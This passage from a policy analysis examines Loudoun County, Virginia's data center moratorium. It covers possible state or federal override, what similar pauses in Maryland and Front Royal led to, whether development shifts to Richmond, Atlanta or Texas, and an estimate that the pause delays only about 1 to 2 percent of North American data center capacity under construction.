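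When Vice President JD Vance was asked about the post, he said that about 99 percent of the backlash came from places where data centers raised electricity bills. He thought companies could solve the problem by building their own power plants. Loudoun doesn't support this argument well, because the Vantage site in Sterling already has its own power plant and neighbors want the company to stop using the plant.

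In October Trump suggested that data center companies pay a "dividend" to communities or their residents. TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026) describes an offer of $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if officials approve the first building of a large campus. Many residents thought this was too little to offset a possible fall in their home values.

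Loudoun has in effect paid such a dividend for years through lower property taxes. Based on the county's estimate of what the tax rate would otherwise be, the average homeowner saves more than $1,400 a year, yet residents still pressed the board for a moratorium. Direct payments might be more popular than avoided tax increases, but the money hasn't settled the dispute over data centers in Loudoun, which has received more of it than any other county.

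Neither the state nor the federal government has yet overridden Loudoun's moratorium. States have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers this unlikely for data centers because voters dislike them so much. Congress would be more likely to intervene, since national security gives some federal politicians a reason to support the industry. Congress has overridden some local zoning rules before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

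Recent bills in Congress are much milder or take the opposite approach. On 16 September the House passed a bill directing states to *consider* federal standards for large electricity users, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). That bill would not change zoning. A bill introduced in June by Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania would protect local governments from developers who sue over a refusal, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026).

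### What has followed other moratoria

The moratoria in the table are too recent to show what rules they will produce, but pauses in Maryland have tended to lead to longer ones. Prince George's County first stopped permits for the last months of 2025, then adopted its two-year moratorium in July 2026. Montgomery County went from six months to 18 in about a month.

Some places have moved toward a ban. Front Royal, a town in northwestern Virginia, adopted a moratorium in June, according to Venable. By the end of July, the town was drafting a policy to keep data centers out of all its zoning districts, States Newsroom reported. In Prince George's County, council chair Krystal Oriadha wanted a full ban but accepted a two-year moratorium as "what the council could agree on", Azha reports in *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*. The fight there started with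 a plan to turn a closed shopping mall into a data center.

Loudoun is less likely to adopt a ban, because the county would lose tax revenue it has come to expect. An extension of the moratorium seems more likely, but it would be harder to defend in court than the first twelve months because the county would have to argue that the halt was still temporary.

There is little evidence on whether companies rush to file before a moratorium. Filings hardly rose before Fairfax County's moratorium in 1974. The Piedmont Environmental Council reports a rush in Loudoun, but it came before a zoning ordinance that protected pending applications. Companies have less reason to hurry if a moratorium freezes pending applications as well as new ones.

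David Lapp, who represents Maryland's residential utility customers, told Azha that moratoria give regulators time to write rules on who pays for the grid. This possible benefit applies less to Loudoun, because Virginia's regulators have already written some of those rules.

### Whether construction moves elsewhere

Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoria can push investment toward places with more predictable rules. This is plausible, though his clients have an interest in discouraging moratoria. The claim is hard to test in Loudoun because companies were already leaving before the moratorium.

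In the first half of 2025, development was already spreading south from Northern Virginia along Interstate 95 toward Richmond, according to the commercial real estate company CBRE. By the end of that year, CleanArc had started a 900-megawatt campus in Caroline County, and Vantage was planning to spend $2 billion in Stafford County, CBRE reports. In February 2026, five months before Briskman's motion, the Richmond energy lawyer Brian Greene thought Loudoun was probably at or near capacity but saw plenty of room farther south, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia’s AI Data Center Gravy Train Shows Signs of Slowing* (2026).

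Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in construction too early for the moratorium to be the cause. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta had 2,882 megawatts under construction and Northern Virginia had 2,420, according to CBRE (2026). Northern Virginia's total still rose by 16.5 percent, though growth had slowed because of land and permitting constraints. The end of by-right approval may have contributed to the slowdown.

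*Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (Hansen, 2026) explains that CBRE mostly counts data centers that companies lease and usually leaves out those that owners build for themselves. Amazon and its competitors build many of their own, so Atlanta's lead might be smaller, or might not exist, in a complete count. Another real estate firm, Cushman & Wakefield, found that Virginia had a quarter of the US capacity under construction in late 2025, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

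A company that gives up on Loudoun because of the moratorium will probably go south or to another state. Moving across the Potomac to Maryland would help little, since Montgomery, Frederick, Prince George's, Anne Arundel and Baltimore counties have all adopted pauses. CBRE's head of data center research, Gordon Dolven, suggests that customers who can't find space in Northern Virginia consider Atlanta or Columbus, Ohio, according to Channel Dive (2026).

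### Whether the moratorium could slow AI

Northern Virginia has almost no spare data center capacity to use if construction is delayed. In mid-2026, only 10.8 of its 4,496.5 megawatts of rental capacity were available, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply Despite Record Construction* (2026). The imaginary company's 100-megawatt data center would need about nine times that much. Customers had already committed to all the capacity due to open in 2026, CBRE (2026) reports, so a company looking for space now has to wait for a building that opens in 2027 or later.

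Because of the shortage, the moratorium benefits owners of existing data centers and of the 23 exempt projects, who will face less new competition in Loudoun for about a year. They could charge higher rents, though rents for large customers in Northern Virginia rose by only 1.5 percent in the first half of 2026.

The moratorium's effect on computing capacity depends mainly on the pending applications. Twenty of them include data centers. If each is for one building of average size, they would need about 380 megawatts at the rate Loudoun's existing buildings use power, or 1,900 at the rate of the hypothetical building. Another 12 applications are only for substations, and delaying them could also hold up buildings that already have approval. If each substation would serve one 100-megawatt building, that adds 1,200 megawatts, for a total of roughly 1,600 to 3,100.

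The real estate firm JLL estimated that North America had more than 35,000 megawatts of data center capacity under construction (cited by the law firm Mintz, 2026). Even if the moratorium delayed every pending project, it would affect 5 to 9 percent of that amount.

The actual share should be much lower. The board would have refused some of these projects, and others would have had to wait for electricity anyway, because Dominion's system of handling connection requests in batches has lengthened the wait for new sites. Some companies will build elsewhere instead. Suppose refusals and power shortages account for half of the megawatts, and companies move half of the rest. That leaves 400 to 800 megawatts, or 1 to 2 percent of what is under construction, arriving about a year late. (Both halves are guesses, and a few campuses the size of Spring Valley among the applications would raise the total.)

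Only part of that capacity would run AI. CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) attributes the region's growth mainly to cloud computing and contrasts it with newer markets where companies are building for AI training. Cloud data centers also run AI, so the two categories overlap.

Loudoun's moratorium is therefore very unlikely to slow AI noticeably by itself. It could matter somewhat more for answering users' questions than for training, which has less need to be near Ashburn. CBRE expects AI companies to want more sites of 25 to 75 megawatts close to users as they deploy their models, and Loudoun is well placed for such sites.

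Moratoria in many places at once could have a larger effect, because each one removes a place where a delayed project might have gone. New York had nearly 12,000 megawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to its grid in May 2026, according to DLA Piper, several times what Loudoun's moratorium is likely to delay. Texas may matter even more, because Bloomberg Government named it in February as a place that could gain as Virginia filled up, and six months later its governor had also paused new projects.
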